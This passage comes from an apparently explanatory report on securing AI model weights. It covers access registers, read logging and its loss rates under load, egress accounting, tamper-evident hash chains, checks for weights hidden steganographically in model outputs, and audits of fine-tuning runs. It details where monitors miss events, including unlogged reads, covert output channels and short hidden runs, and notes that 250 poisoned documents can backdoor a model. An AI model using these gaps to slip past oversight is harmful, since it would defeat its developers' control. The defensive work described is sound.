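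The register should distinguish copies that the developer has checked from copies that a partner has reported. A partner's signed statement that it has deleted its copy may support a legal claim later, but it does not rule out other copies. To look for them, the developer could ask for a scan by someone outside the team that holds the weights, or for permission to run its own.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

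In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka challenged Anthropic's security claims. The dispute concerned ASL-3, a standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that sets protections for more dangerous models. As Habryka quoted the policy, the standard covered corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", who had or could request access to systems that process weights.

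Habryka inferred from Claude's availability that its weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. He argued that a provider's espionage team, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He doubted that Anthropic had tamper-proof records of who had physical access, or could confirm that a provider's records were accurate. He reasoned that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, so the policy promised protection against such a team, which Anthropic probably could not provide. He estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

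Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception. He said he could not discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. He also thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner organisation who had authorised access, and said he would push for clearer wording.

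Later in the exchange, Karnofsky narrowed the exclusion, saying he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He thought the standard covered partner employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff could not access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success.

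Karnofsky's narrower reading removes much of the disagreement about who was in scope, but not about whether the providers' controls would hold. Outsiders can't settle that question because the arrangements are confidential. In February 2026, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and defined them by access to "systems that process model weights", but the definition didn't specify whether a provider's employees could be insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that the company expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. It is sensible for the register to record who at each provider has authorised access and, separately, who can physically reach the machines.

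### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Two early leaks involved models that their developers had already shared or planned to share. In 2023, Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. Volkov and colleagues mention speculation that the leak was deliberate, but they do not identify the person responsible or report that Meta did.

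A register of recipients would have given Meta a list of possible sources of the leak, but it might not have identified the actual one. If every recipient has the same file, the leaked copy's hash identifies the model but not the recipient. A developer can make small, distinct changes to each recipient's weights so that a leaked file can be traced to one of them. The developer then has to register each version separately, and the changes help only if they survive any conversion of the file.

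In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked. According to reports that Volkov and colleagues summarise, Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. That is a more specific source than any they report for LLaMA. They don't explain whether the evidence came from the file, access records or a confession, so the case isn't evidence that a register or a hidden mark would have worked.

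Neither company could recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues likewise point out that a developer who publishes a model on purpose can later stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. After a leak, the developer can mark the version as leaked in its register, but it can no longer list every location or custodian.

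## Recording reads and copies, and protecting the record

A register shows where copies of the weights should be, but a person can read one of them without changing anything in the register. To record the read, a developer needs an entry from some system that handles the request or the data. Five kinds of system can supply one, and each has gaps:

| Recording point | What it can record | What it leaves out |
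|---|---|---|
| Storage service | The account, file, time and amount of data sent | Reads of copies kept elsewhere |
| Key-management service | Each request to use a decryption key | Reads by a machine that already has the key, and reads of unencrypted copies |
| Operating system | The program and account that opened a file on one machine | Activity on machines without auditing, and entries dropped under heavy load |
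| Network boundary | The volume, time, source and destination of outbound data | Copies that stay inside the network, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Approval system | Who asked for access, who agreed and why | Whether the read took place, and automated reads that need no approval |

The 14:02 read in the earlier example should leave entries in four of the five systems. The storage service records 2 TB going to training server 18. The key-management service records a request to decrypt the files, and the operating system on server 18 records that the fine-tuning service opened them. The approval system holds request 1093. The network boundary should have no entry because the data stayed inside the network. If an investigator finds only three of the four entries, one of the systems probably failed to record the read.

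### Storage and key services

The storage service is the natural place to start recording reads because it handles every request for the files it holds, but its log does not cover copies held elsewhere. If a server caches the weights on its own disk, it can restart from the cache without contacting the storage service, whose log will not show that read.

Many developers rent storage from a cloud provider, whose default settings may not log reads. Providers usually separate administrative events, such as changing the permissions on a storage area, from data events, such as reading a file in it. In 2025, Amazon's CloudTrail and Google Cloud's audit logs recorded administrative events automatically, but customers had to turn on logging for reads of files in ordinary cloud storage. Amazon also offered a separate access log for its S3 storage service, but did not guarantee an entry for every request.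 With such defaults, a developer could have a full history of who was allowed to read a checkpoint without any record of who had read it. Providers change their settings, so the developer should check the current ones and then read a harmless file to see whether an entry appears.

A key-management service can supply a second record if the developer encrypts the weights. Typically, the service keeps a master key and uses it to decrypt a data key, which it sends to the machine that needs the file. The service can log each request for a data key. The log entry also identifies the checkpoint if every checkpoint has its own key, but the entry is much less specific if one key covers a whole storage area.

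The number of key requests need not match the number of reads. If a machine keeps a data key in memory for an hour and opens the file 30 times in that hour, the storage log should have 30 entries and the key log only one. A developer has to know how long machines keep their keys before treating the difference as a sign of missing records. The key log is most useful when a different team runs the key service, because a mistake by the storage team is then less likely to affect both logs.

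### Operating-system auditing under load

A program opens or reads a file by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Auditing software can record these calls for every program on a machine, whereas an application's own log covers only the actions its designers chose to include. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, give this as a reason to use system-call logs when investigating serious intrusions. But if a busy server makes calls faster than the auditing software can record them, the software has to slow the server or drop entries.

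Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *EAudit*, measured both effects on a computer with two processor cores. They set up four auditing tools to record roughly the same information and ran test programs whose system calls they could count in advance. One program imitated a mail server, and another repeatedly started a small command.

In the mail-server test at full speed, the research tool CamFlow lost about 66 percent of the events the team was counting, and ProvBPF, another research tool, lost about 98 percent. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only after the team slowed the tests to about a third of their normal speed. Auditd, the standard Linux tool, lost nothing but made the mail-server test take about eight times as long and the other test about five times as long.

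Sekar and colleagues then built eAudit, which stores entries in a compact format and uses two levels of memory buffer to absorb bursts. They report that it avoided data loss at peak loads where the best earlier systems lost over 90 percent of the data. Its overhead was 4.5 percent on the benchmarks from their first experiment.

A later comparison did find some loss in eAudit. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran seven stress tests on a virtual machine with 36 logical processor cores and repeated each one 30 times. They compared eAudit with QuickLog2, which adds tamper detection to auditd, and with their own tool, NITRO, which has tamper detection built in. They also tested a version of eAudit to which they had added NITRO's method of signing entries. At the heaviest load, the tools lost these shares of their entries:

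| Tool | Lowest loss in any test | Highest loss in any test |
|---|---:|---:|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with signing added | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | 0% | 4.9% |
| NITRO | 0% | 2.2% |

All four did best while compiling the Linux kernel and worst on a program that reads and writes in a tight loop. Different test loads may explain QuickLog2's result, given that auditd lost nothing in the 2024 study. Sekar and colleagues ran single-threaded tests, which auditd slowed until it could keep up, while Zhao and colleagues used 16 threads and blame auditd for discarding entries at that load. They also designed the winning tool, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

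The two eAudit rows matter most for completeness. Adding signatures made the surviving entries harder to alter unnoticed but raised the worst loss from 4.9 to 52.1 percent. NITRO avoids most of this loss by signing entries separately on each processor core and timing the transfers between buffers. A developer who adds tamper detection to an existing log should therefore remeasure how many events the log captures.

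Filtering also reduces the load, but it can remove events that matter. A variant called NITRO-R discards an entry if it duplicates one from about a second earlier, which cut redundant entries by 88 percent in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues report that it lost no "effective" log data, but it does remove repeated reads of the same file, which a developer needs in order to count every read of a checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues prefer the unfiltered version for government facilities and critical infrastructure.

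None of these tests involved a server loading model weights. The stress tests make huge numbers of small calls, while a log that records each opening of a weight file once would have far less to write. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how many weight reads a developer's log would miss, but they are good evidence that an auditing tool can miss much of the activity even while it is running.

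### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, one of which requires a second employee to approve requests for access to them. This makes it less likely that a single compromised person or account could open the weights. It also creates a record before the read, in a system that can be separate from the storage log. If the entry in the storage log is later lost, the developer still has the request, with both people's names.

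Suppose staff approve 40 requests in a month, each for one read. If the storage log contains 39 matching reads, either someone never used their permission or the log missed a read. The developer can ask the person and look for traces at the other recording points. If the log contains 41 reads, someone read the weights without approval or used one approval twice. The comparison is less precise when an approval lasts several days and allows any number of reads, because the developer doesn't know how many entries to expect.

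Approval records mainly cover access by people. Serving software may load weights thousands of times a month as machines start and stop, which is too often for anyone to sensibly approve each load. The developer can instead approve the software and its configuration once, then compare the loads with a separate record of mach­ine starts.

An approval also doesn't show that the second person gave the request much thought. Anthropic describes this problem among employees who review the commands that its programming tool, Claude Code, proposes. It judges their review to be weak, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and reviewers become less careful. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests to read weights should be much rarer and may get more attention, but the more requests there are, the greater the risk that reviewers approve them out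 of habit. This is another reason to give staff interfaces that make direct reads unnecessary.

The approval system and the storage log are only partly independent. If both rely on the same sign-in service, an error in that service can put the same wrong name in both records.

### Counting what leaves the network

Anthropic also limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments, so copying several terabytes out takes longer and is easier to detect. Sending a 1.05 TB model (8.4 trillion bits) would take 2 hours 20 minutes at one gigabit per second and 23 hours 20 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The limit gives staff time to respond if someone notices the transfer.

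The devices at the network boundary can count outbound bytes whether or not the storage service has logged a read. But a single total for the whole company is of little use for finding a stolen copy. If the company sends out 500 TB a day, the copy's share is

1.05 / 500 = 0.0021, or 0.21 percent.

If the ordinary daily total varies by 2 percent, it rises and falls by 10 TB, nearly ten times the size of the copy, so nobody could tell from the totals that a copy had left.

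The same transfer stands out in a narrower count. If the part of the network that holds the weights normally sends 0.05 TB a day to the outside, one extra copy brings that day's total to 1.10 TB, 22 times the usual amount. Developers therefore need separate counts for each environment, sender and destination. Network segmentation, another of Anthropic's controls, helps by separating sensitive systems from the rest.

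Egress accounting means explaining these counts in the way a bookkeeper explains a bank balance. Suppose the protected environment sent out 3.20 TB in one day:

| Outbound data | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Two approved deliveries of the model to a cloud provider | 2.10 TB |
| Usual background traffic | 0.05 TB |
| Unexplained | 1.05 TB |
| Total | 3.20 TB |

The remainder is the size of one copy, so the developer would need to investigate immediately. It could be a harmless retry of a failed delivery, which the storage log and the cloud provider's records should confirm. Compressing or reformatting the weights changes their size, so the developer should explain any large remainder, even if it doesn't match the size of a known model.

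Most of Anthropic's other controls make the remaining records easier to interpret. Only company-managed, approved devices can sign in to systems containing weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices. Employees sign in with physical security keys, and privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. The company rejects operations on sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations. An unexpected machine, program or location in the log should be a clearer warning than it would be without these restrictions. Anthropic also gathers its logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies, but it does not publish what share of events reaches the central log.

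### How a hash chain reveals changes

The developer also has to protect the log entries. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include "tamper-proof logging" among the requirements for secure AI infrastructure. Strictly speaking, a tamper-proof log prevents changes, often with special hardware, while a tamper-evident log makes them detectable. Hash chains and Merkle trees make a log tamper-evident, and write-once storage is meant to prevent changes.

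A toy hash chain shows how each fingerprint depends on the one before it. Each record has a three-digit code, and its fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of that code and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The first record uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Record | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. Someone reads copy C | 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2. Someone copies it to a backup | 226 | 7 × 417 + 226 = 3,145 | 145 |
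| 3. Someone deletes copy B | 305 | 7 × 145 + 305 = 1,320 | 320 |

The developer stores the final fingerprint, 320, in a separate place. To check the log later, an auditor repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the code of record 2 to 227, its fingerprint becomes 146 and the final one becomes 327. If someone has removed record 2, the final fingerprint is 224. Neither matches 320, so the auditor knows that the log has changed. If the developer also kept the intermediate fingerprints safely, the auditor can compare them to find where the change begins.

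The toy calculation is not secure, because anyone could find different codes that also produce 320. Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which prevents this. Many logging systems also mix a secret key into each fingerprint. QuickLog2, NITRO and WinSeal (Mishra and Sekar's tool) use a new key for each entry, so an intruder who later takes over the machine cannot forge fingerprints for earlier entries.

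### Merkle trees, write-once storage and witnesses

An auditor checking one record in a long chain may have to process many others. A Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for hashing a checkpoint's layers, makes this faster. With four records, A to D, the logging system combines the hashes of A and B, does the same for C and D, and then combines the two results into a single value called the root.

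To prove that record C is in the log, the developer gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with D's, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the contents of A, B or D, which may include sensitive information about other projects. For a log of about a million records, the proof requires only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

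Both structures depend on a trustworthy copy of the final fingerprint or root. Write-once storage can hold that copy and the records themselves, because it accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. WinSeal applies the same idea by sending entries to a locked-down remote server as they arise. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, entries reached the server in an average of 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, and the total overhead was 9.5 percent, or 15 percent with cryptographic tamper detection. Remote storage also keeps the records available if someone deletes them from the original machine, where a hash chain can reveal the deletion but can't restore the records.

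An outside witness adds protection against the people who run the log. For example, the developer could send the latest root every hour to an auditor or another organisation, which stores it with the time. The developer could not then present a different version of the log for that period without contradicting the witness's record. The witness receives only a short number, so it does not learn who read which checkpoint.

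### What an intact chain leaves out

An intact chain can still lack events, and so can a log protected by the other methods. Suppose a second person read copy C between records 1 and 2 of the toy chain, but the storage service had not been set up to log reads. The log would still contain three records with a final fingerprint of 320, and the auditor's calculation would match. The Merkle root would also be valid, the write-once storage would hold exactly what it received, and the witness would confirm a log that lacks one of the two reads.

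Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. If entries 88213 and 88215 reach the central log but 88214 doesn't, the developer knows an entry is missing but not what it contained. The developer can also calculate the share of numbered entries that arrived, which is 99.9 percent if a system issued 10,000 numbers and the log received 9,990 entries.

If a storage server numbers each event as it happens, gaps in the numbers reveal later losses, including those in the server's own buffers or on the way to the central log. If the central log assigns numbers on arrival, entries lost before then leave no gap. WinSeal assigns numbers early, while the operating system is handling the call. It also derives each entry's signing key from the entry's number, so an auditor can still verify later entries after a few have gone missing. In some earlier designs, one lost record made all the later ones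 impossible to verify.

A gap in the sequence numbers becomes visible only when a later entry arrives. If 88216 is the last number a server issues and its entry never arrives, the central log ends at 88215 with no visible gap. A logging system can reveal the loss by sending heartbeats, which are small records sent at fixed intervals to report that the system is working and give the last sequence number it issued. In this example, a heartbeat giving 88216 would show that an entry was missing.

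Heartbeats also help the developer interpret a lack of log entries. A storage server that sends no entries all night may have had no requests, or its logging may have failed. With a heartbeat each minute, the developer could see that logging had stopped at, for example, 02:10 and resumed at 02:40. The developer then couldn't tell whether anyone had read a checkpoint during that half hour, unless another recording point covered it. Heartbeats add little data, since a thousand machines would send 1.44 million a day, or less than 0.3 GB at 200 bytes each.

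A heartbeat shows that part of the logging system is running, but not that the system is set to record reads. A server with data events turned off could send regular heartbeats and unbroken sequence numbers for years. To detect the missing reads, a developer needs evidence from outside the log, such as an approval with no matching read or a test event that leaves no entry.

### Checking that outputs came from the stated weights

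Egress limits help less with a model's answers, because the developer wants those to leave the network. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder-controlled inference server that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. The volume of traffic could look normal, so counting outbound bytes might not reveal the theft.

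Their method relies on the fact that a model's output is almost repeatable. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software chooses one with the help of a random number. If the developer saves the seed, the starting value from which the software generates those numbers, another machine can repeat the choices. The check has four steps:

1. The gateway between the inference server and the users logs each input and output, with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
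2. A separate verification server selects logged exchanges at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token with that seed.
4. It flags tokens that are too unlikely, and the security team investigates any worrying pattern.

The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues put the efficiency gain at three to five times for short texts, and more for long ones. Checking only a sample of messages reduces the computation further. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

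The verification server can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and the difference sometimes changes which token comes out. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2 percent of positions. The server has to accept any plausible token at those positions, which leaves an intruder a little room to hide information.

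Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much hidden information an answer can carry. A position where the server would accept *k* different tokens can carry up to log₂ *k* bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries none and a position with two can carry one bit. Adding up all the positions gives a ceiling for the whole answer. For example, a 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at 10 positions and one everywhere else can carry at most 10 hidden bits. Without any check, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it could carry about 8,600. The real calculation is less favourable because the scoring is imperfect. For the largest model, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible score.

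The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. An intruder would therefore need at least 200 times as long to smuggle out the model's weights in its answers. For a 1 TB model that produces about 1 TB of answers a day, the minimum time rises from roughly one day to more than 200 days.

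The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, so a security team's workload would depend heavily on which is right.

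The limit on hidden information also depends on a complete log. The verification server samples only logged answers, so it can never check one that left without an entry. Suppose the log captures 99 percent of the 1 TB of daily answers. In the worst case, the unlogged 1 percent is all stolen data, or 0.01 TB a day. The logged answers could carry another 0.00495 TB a day under the 0.5 percent limit. Even if verification works perfectly, 1 TB of stolen data could then leave in 67 days instead of 200.

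Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, assuming that the log contains every message and that nobody can alter it afterwards. To protect it, they suggest one Merkle tree for inference records and another for model checkpoints. Other systems would act as a kind of witness by keeping the hashes they had encountered and periodically checking that these were still in the trees. These measures protect records after the gateway has written them, so the developer still needs another way to confirm that every answer passes through the gateway and is logged.

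The method assumes that the intruder can't predict the sample, influence the random numbers or send data out by some other route. The prompts in the experiments came from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether a hostile user could find prompts that allow more hidden information. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. They expect the method to extend to it, though some versions would leave more room for hidden data.

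Anthropic has gone beyond laboratory tests but has published far less detail. Its verification prototype runs on production inference, the systems that answer real users. One of the Rinberg paper's five authors works at Anthropic, but the company does not say whether the prototype uses the paper's method. Anthropic used to call the project "provable inference" and now prefers "inference verification" because it believes several techniques could give high assurance.

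Anthropic began signing its internal token traffic while building the prototype. A signature lets the receiving system check that a stream of tokens has not changed since the sender signed it. The company reports that the signatures have caught one integrity glitch, which it describes as extremely rare and benign. This is evidence that the check can find a real fault in working systems. But Anthropic has not published an error rate or a limit on hidden information comparable to Rinberg and colleagues' figure, and one detected glitch is not enough to estimate how many others the signatures missed.

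## Recording fine-tuning runs and the models they produce

In the toxin example, an investigator who finds the new file in the access log would still want to know what data and training program the fine-tuning run used, and where the resulting model is now. The record of the run should include these details.

### What a run record holds

A full record of the toxin run might look like this, again with invented values:

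| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | W-312, copy C, with its checksum | Links the new model to its source |
| Data | Dataset T-40, version 3, with a checksum and the order of the examples | Shows what the model learned from |
| Code | Version 7e1c of the training program, with the versions of its libraries | Different code can produce a different model |
| Settings | Rank-16 adapter, learning rate 0.0002, 600 steps | Shows how long and how strongly the run trained the model |
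| Random seed | 42 | Fixes the random choices during training |
| Hardware | Training server 18, eight accelerators of one type | Different chips round numbers differently |
| Person | Employee 4417 | Identifies who is responsible |
| Approval | Request 1093 | Shows who agreed to the run, and for what purpose |
| Outputs | Adapter W-340 and 12 checkpoints, each with a checksum | Lists every new file that needs protection |
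| Later location | Link to the register entry for W-340 | The files may move after the run ends |

The parent model, person, approval and outputs are enough to trace a derived model. The remaining technical fields let someone repeat the run and check that it produces the same model.

The data field needs a checksum because a small change to the data can have a large effect. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Replacing 250 rows would leave a dataset's name and row count unchanged.

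Repeating a run from the middle takes more information than the table lists. According to *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), each saved checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimiser's running averages (which determine how far each weight moves), the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in both the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, the repeated run can drift away from the original even if it starts from the right weights.

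### Voluntary and enforced records

Researchers often record their runs with an experiment tracker, a program that saves each run's settings and results for comparison. The open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues built for their audit-trail proposal collects similar information. A researcher adds a callback, a short piece of code that the training software runs at set moments, to the training script. The callback writes an entry when the run starts and ends, after each pass through the data and each evaluation, and whenever the software saves a checkpoint. The entries include the learning rate, batch size, seed, output folder and latest test results.

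If the researcher leaves out the callback, the run proceeds normally, the library records nothing, and the log's hash chain remains intact. Other parts of the record also depend on people. The researcher chooses the model's identifier and registers the dataset with a separate command, in which the checksum is optional. Staff enter approvals by hand. Ojewale and colleagues present the library as a proof of concept and leave studies of its use in real organisations to future work, so there is no evidence yet of what share of runs it would capture.

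A job scheduler, the software that assigns a shared cluster's chips to people's jobs, can supply a record that doesn't depend on the researcher's memory. Nobody can use those chips without a job, so the scheduler can record the account, the number of chips and the start and end times of every job. By default, though, it has little information about what each job did, so a fine-tuning run and a weather simulation could look much the same in its records.

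The developer can reconcile the two records. If the scheduler lists 200 fine-tuning jobs in a month and the experiment tracker has entries for 170, researchers failed to record at least 30 jobs, and the developer knows whom to ask about them. The tracker can also have more entries than the scheduler. A researcher who reserves eight chips for a day may make five short runs in that time, which the scheduler would list as one job and the tracker as five.

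The developer can get a fuller record by making the scheduler collect it. Ojewale and colleagues list job wrappers, which start other programs and record details about them, as a possible source of events. A wrapper could block any job that uses dangerous weights unless it has the parent model's identity, the dataset's checksum and a valid approval. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar rule for deployment, requiring an approval in the log before a model goes live. Enforcing these requirements when a job starts should capture far more runs than a voluntary callback, but it doesn't cover machines outside the scheduler's control, such as a researcher's workstation.

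### Why derived models are easy to lose

Most of the weights in a fine-tuned model can be identical to its parent's. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the training program leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here W₀ is an original weight matrix, B and A are the new matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. If W₀ is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67,108,864 numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they hold

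2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers,

or 0.39 percent of the original. At 16 bits per number, the adapter for this matrix takes up about half a megabyte, while the matrix itself takes up 134 megabytes.

Whole adapters are small too. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters, which would take up roughly 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. One of their adapter checkpoints was only 61 MB, including the optimiser's averages, so a storage scan that selects files by size could easily miss it. In the earlier egress example, where the protected environment sent out 50 GB of ordinary traffic a day, sending out this checkpoint would add about 0.1 percent.

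An adapter does nothing without its base model, so losing one is less serious than losing a full set of weights. But an adapter may contain the changes the developer most wants to protect, such as those that remove the model's refusals. Anyone who already has the base model would need only this small file to run the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also be quick. Xia and colleagues' 100-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about six minutes on one graphics card. For one part of their study, they made 54 runs of 100 or 200 steps, each producing its own set of adapted weights. A team working at that pace could easily fall behind if it had to name and register every result by hand.

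### Accounting for chip time

A developer can also look for missing run records by checking whether the recorded jobs account for all of its chips' time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting. An operator verifies all its workloads and shows that their total computation equals the capacity of its data centres, so no capacity remains for a hidden job.

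In practice, some chip-hours usually remain unverified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities and a verifier checks it, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. To estimate total chip-hours, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. It describes chip-hours as a fairly coarse measure, but a familiar one because the industry bills by them.

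The method suits large runs. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

in 30 days. If idle time, crashed jobs and measurement errors leave 1 percent unexplained, the remainder is 72,000 chip-hours. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take an Nvidia H100 chip 3,640 days at full speed. That is about 87,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 percent of the cluster's month, so the accounts could just rule out a hidden run of that size.

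Fine-tuning runs are much smaller. An unrecorded job that runs on 8 chips for 24 hours uses 192 chip-hours, or 0.0027 percent of the total, so 375 such jobs would fit within the 1 percent remainder.

Keeping a separate account for each server helps, as it does with outbound traffic. A server with eight chips provides 5,760 chip-hours in 30 days, so the same job uses 3.3 percent of that total and exceeds a 1 percent remainder. But a six-minute run on one chip uses only 0.1 chip-hours, or 0.002 percent of the total. Compute accounting is therefore good evidence against a hidden large training run but very weak evidence that a developer has recorded all its fine-tuning.

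Scher and Thiergart think rival states would find it difficult to rule out even large runs, because re-running the work would require a data centre that both sides trusted. A developer checking its own staff has an easier job, since it owns the machines and can inspect the code, but it still can't infer a short run from a total too imprecise to show it.

### Replaying parts of a run

If a training run has a record, a developer can test the record's accuracy by repeating part of the run. Shavit's 2023 proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs used this idea. Firmware, the built-in software on each chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could then ask which run had produced a snapshot and check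 the answer by repeating short segments of that run.

Shavit adapted the idea of repeating part of the training from a 2021 method called Proof-of-Learning. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next, and checks that the result is close to the recorded checkpoint. Other researchers later found ways to fool the original version, and Shavit left open the problem of designing a provably secure method.

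Newer systems add a stricter order of events:

1. The training program saves checkpoints during the run and records hashes of the data, settings and results of each step.
2. When the run ends, the trainer seals the records by giving the auditor a final hash that covers them all.
3. The auditor then chooses steps at random.
4. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the sealed record.

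The auditor chooses only after the seal because a trainer who knew the choice in advance could make sure that those steps were correct. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor chooses *s* of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a 200-step run and ten choices, the chance is 5 percent if one step is false, 23 percent if five are and 41 percent if ten are. Repeating the steps in between raises the chance of detection, because the auditor checks those as well.

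### What ReplayAudit detected

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds with ReplayAudit, a system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company reports the loss (a measure of the model's error) and the size of the weight change at every step. ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are. In the experiments, it took about 80 percent of its sample from the most unusual 15 percent of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

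The main test used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The researchers planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. In the one random audit, ReplayAudit sampled ten steps, passed the first seven it checked and stopped after rejecting step 35, where the reported change was zero and the recomputed change was about 0.085. The sample did not include step 19, and the audit ended before it reached step 51. ReplayAudit caught both faults when the researchers directed it to those steps.

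The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. It shows that the whole procedure works on a real run, but one audit can't establish a detection rate.

The ranking was much better at finding false steps with a changed learning rate than those with a skipped update. Xia and colleagues altered five steps in each 200-step run, either quadrupling the learning rate or skipping the update. The 15 percent of steps ranked most unusual included 9 of the 15 with a quadrupled learning rate but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update.

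To compare costs, they worked out how many steps an auditor would have to choose for at least a 90 percent chance of hitting an altered one. They then timed audits of that size on an honest 100-step run of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Alteration | Steps chosen at random | Median time | Steps chosen with ranking | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five altered learning rates | 37 | 265 seconds | 12 | 135 seconds |
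| Ten altered learning rates | 20 | 189 seconds | 6 | 63 seconds |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 265 seconds | 46 | 365 seconds |

All 29 audits of the honest run passed, and all nine audits of altered runs ended in rejection. But the researchers knew which steps they had altered and used that to set the sample sizes. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and the ranking depends on figures the trainer supplies. The savings in the first two rows are therefore closer to a best case than to what a real auditor should expect.

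Sampling may not save time on short runs. Auditing every step of the 100-step run took 766 seconds because ReplayAudit checked each step separately and repeated many of the same intervals, running 395 steps in total. At that pace, repeating all 100 steps once, in order, would take about 194 seconds, less than the random audit of 37 steps took. A developer worried about a six-minute fine-tuning run could repeat the whole run instead of sampling it.

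### Getting the same numbers twice

Replay is difficult because the rounding differences that complicate checks on a model's answers also affect the weights that training produces. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice. It rounds 100.4 to 100 each time, so the total stays at 100. If it instead adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds the resulting 0.8 to 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

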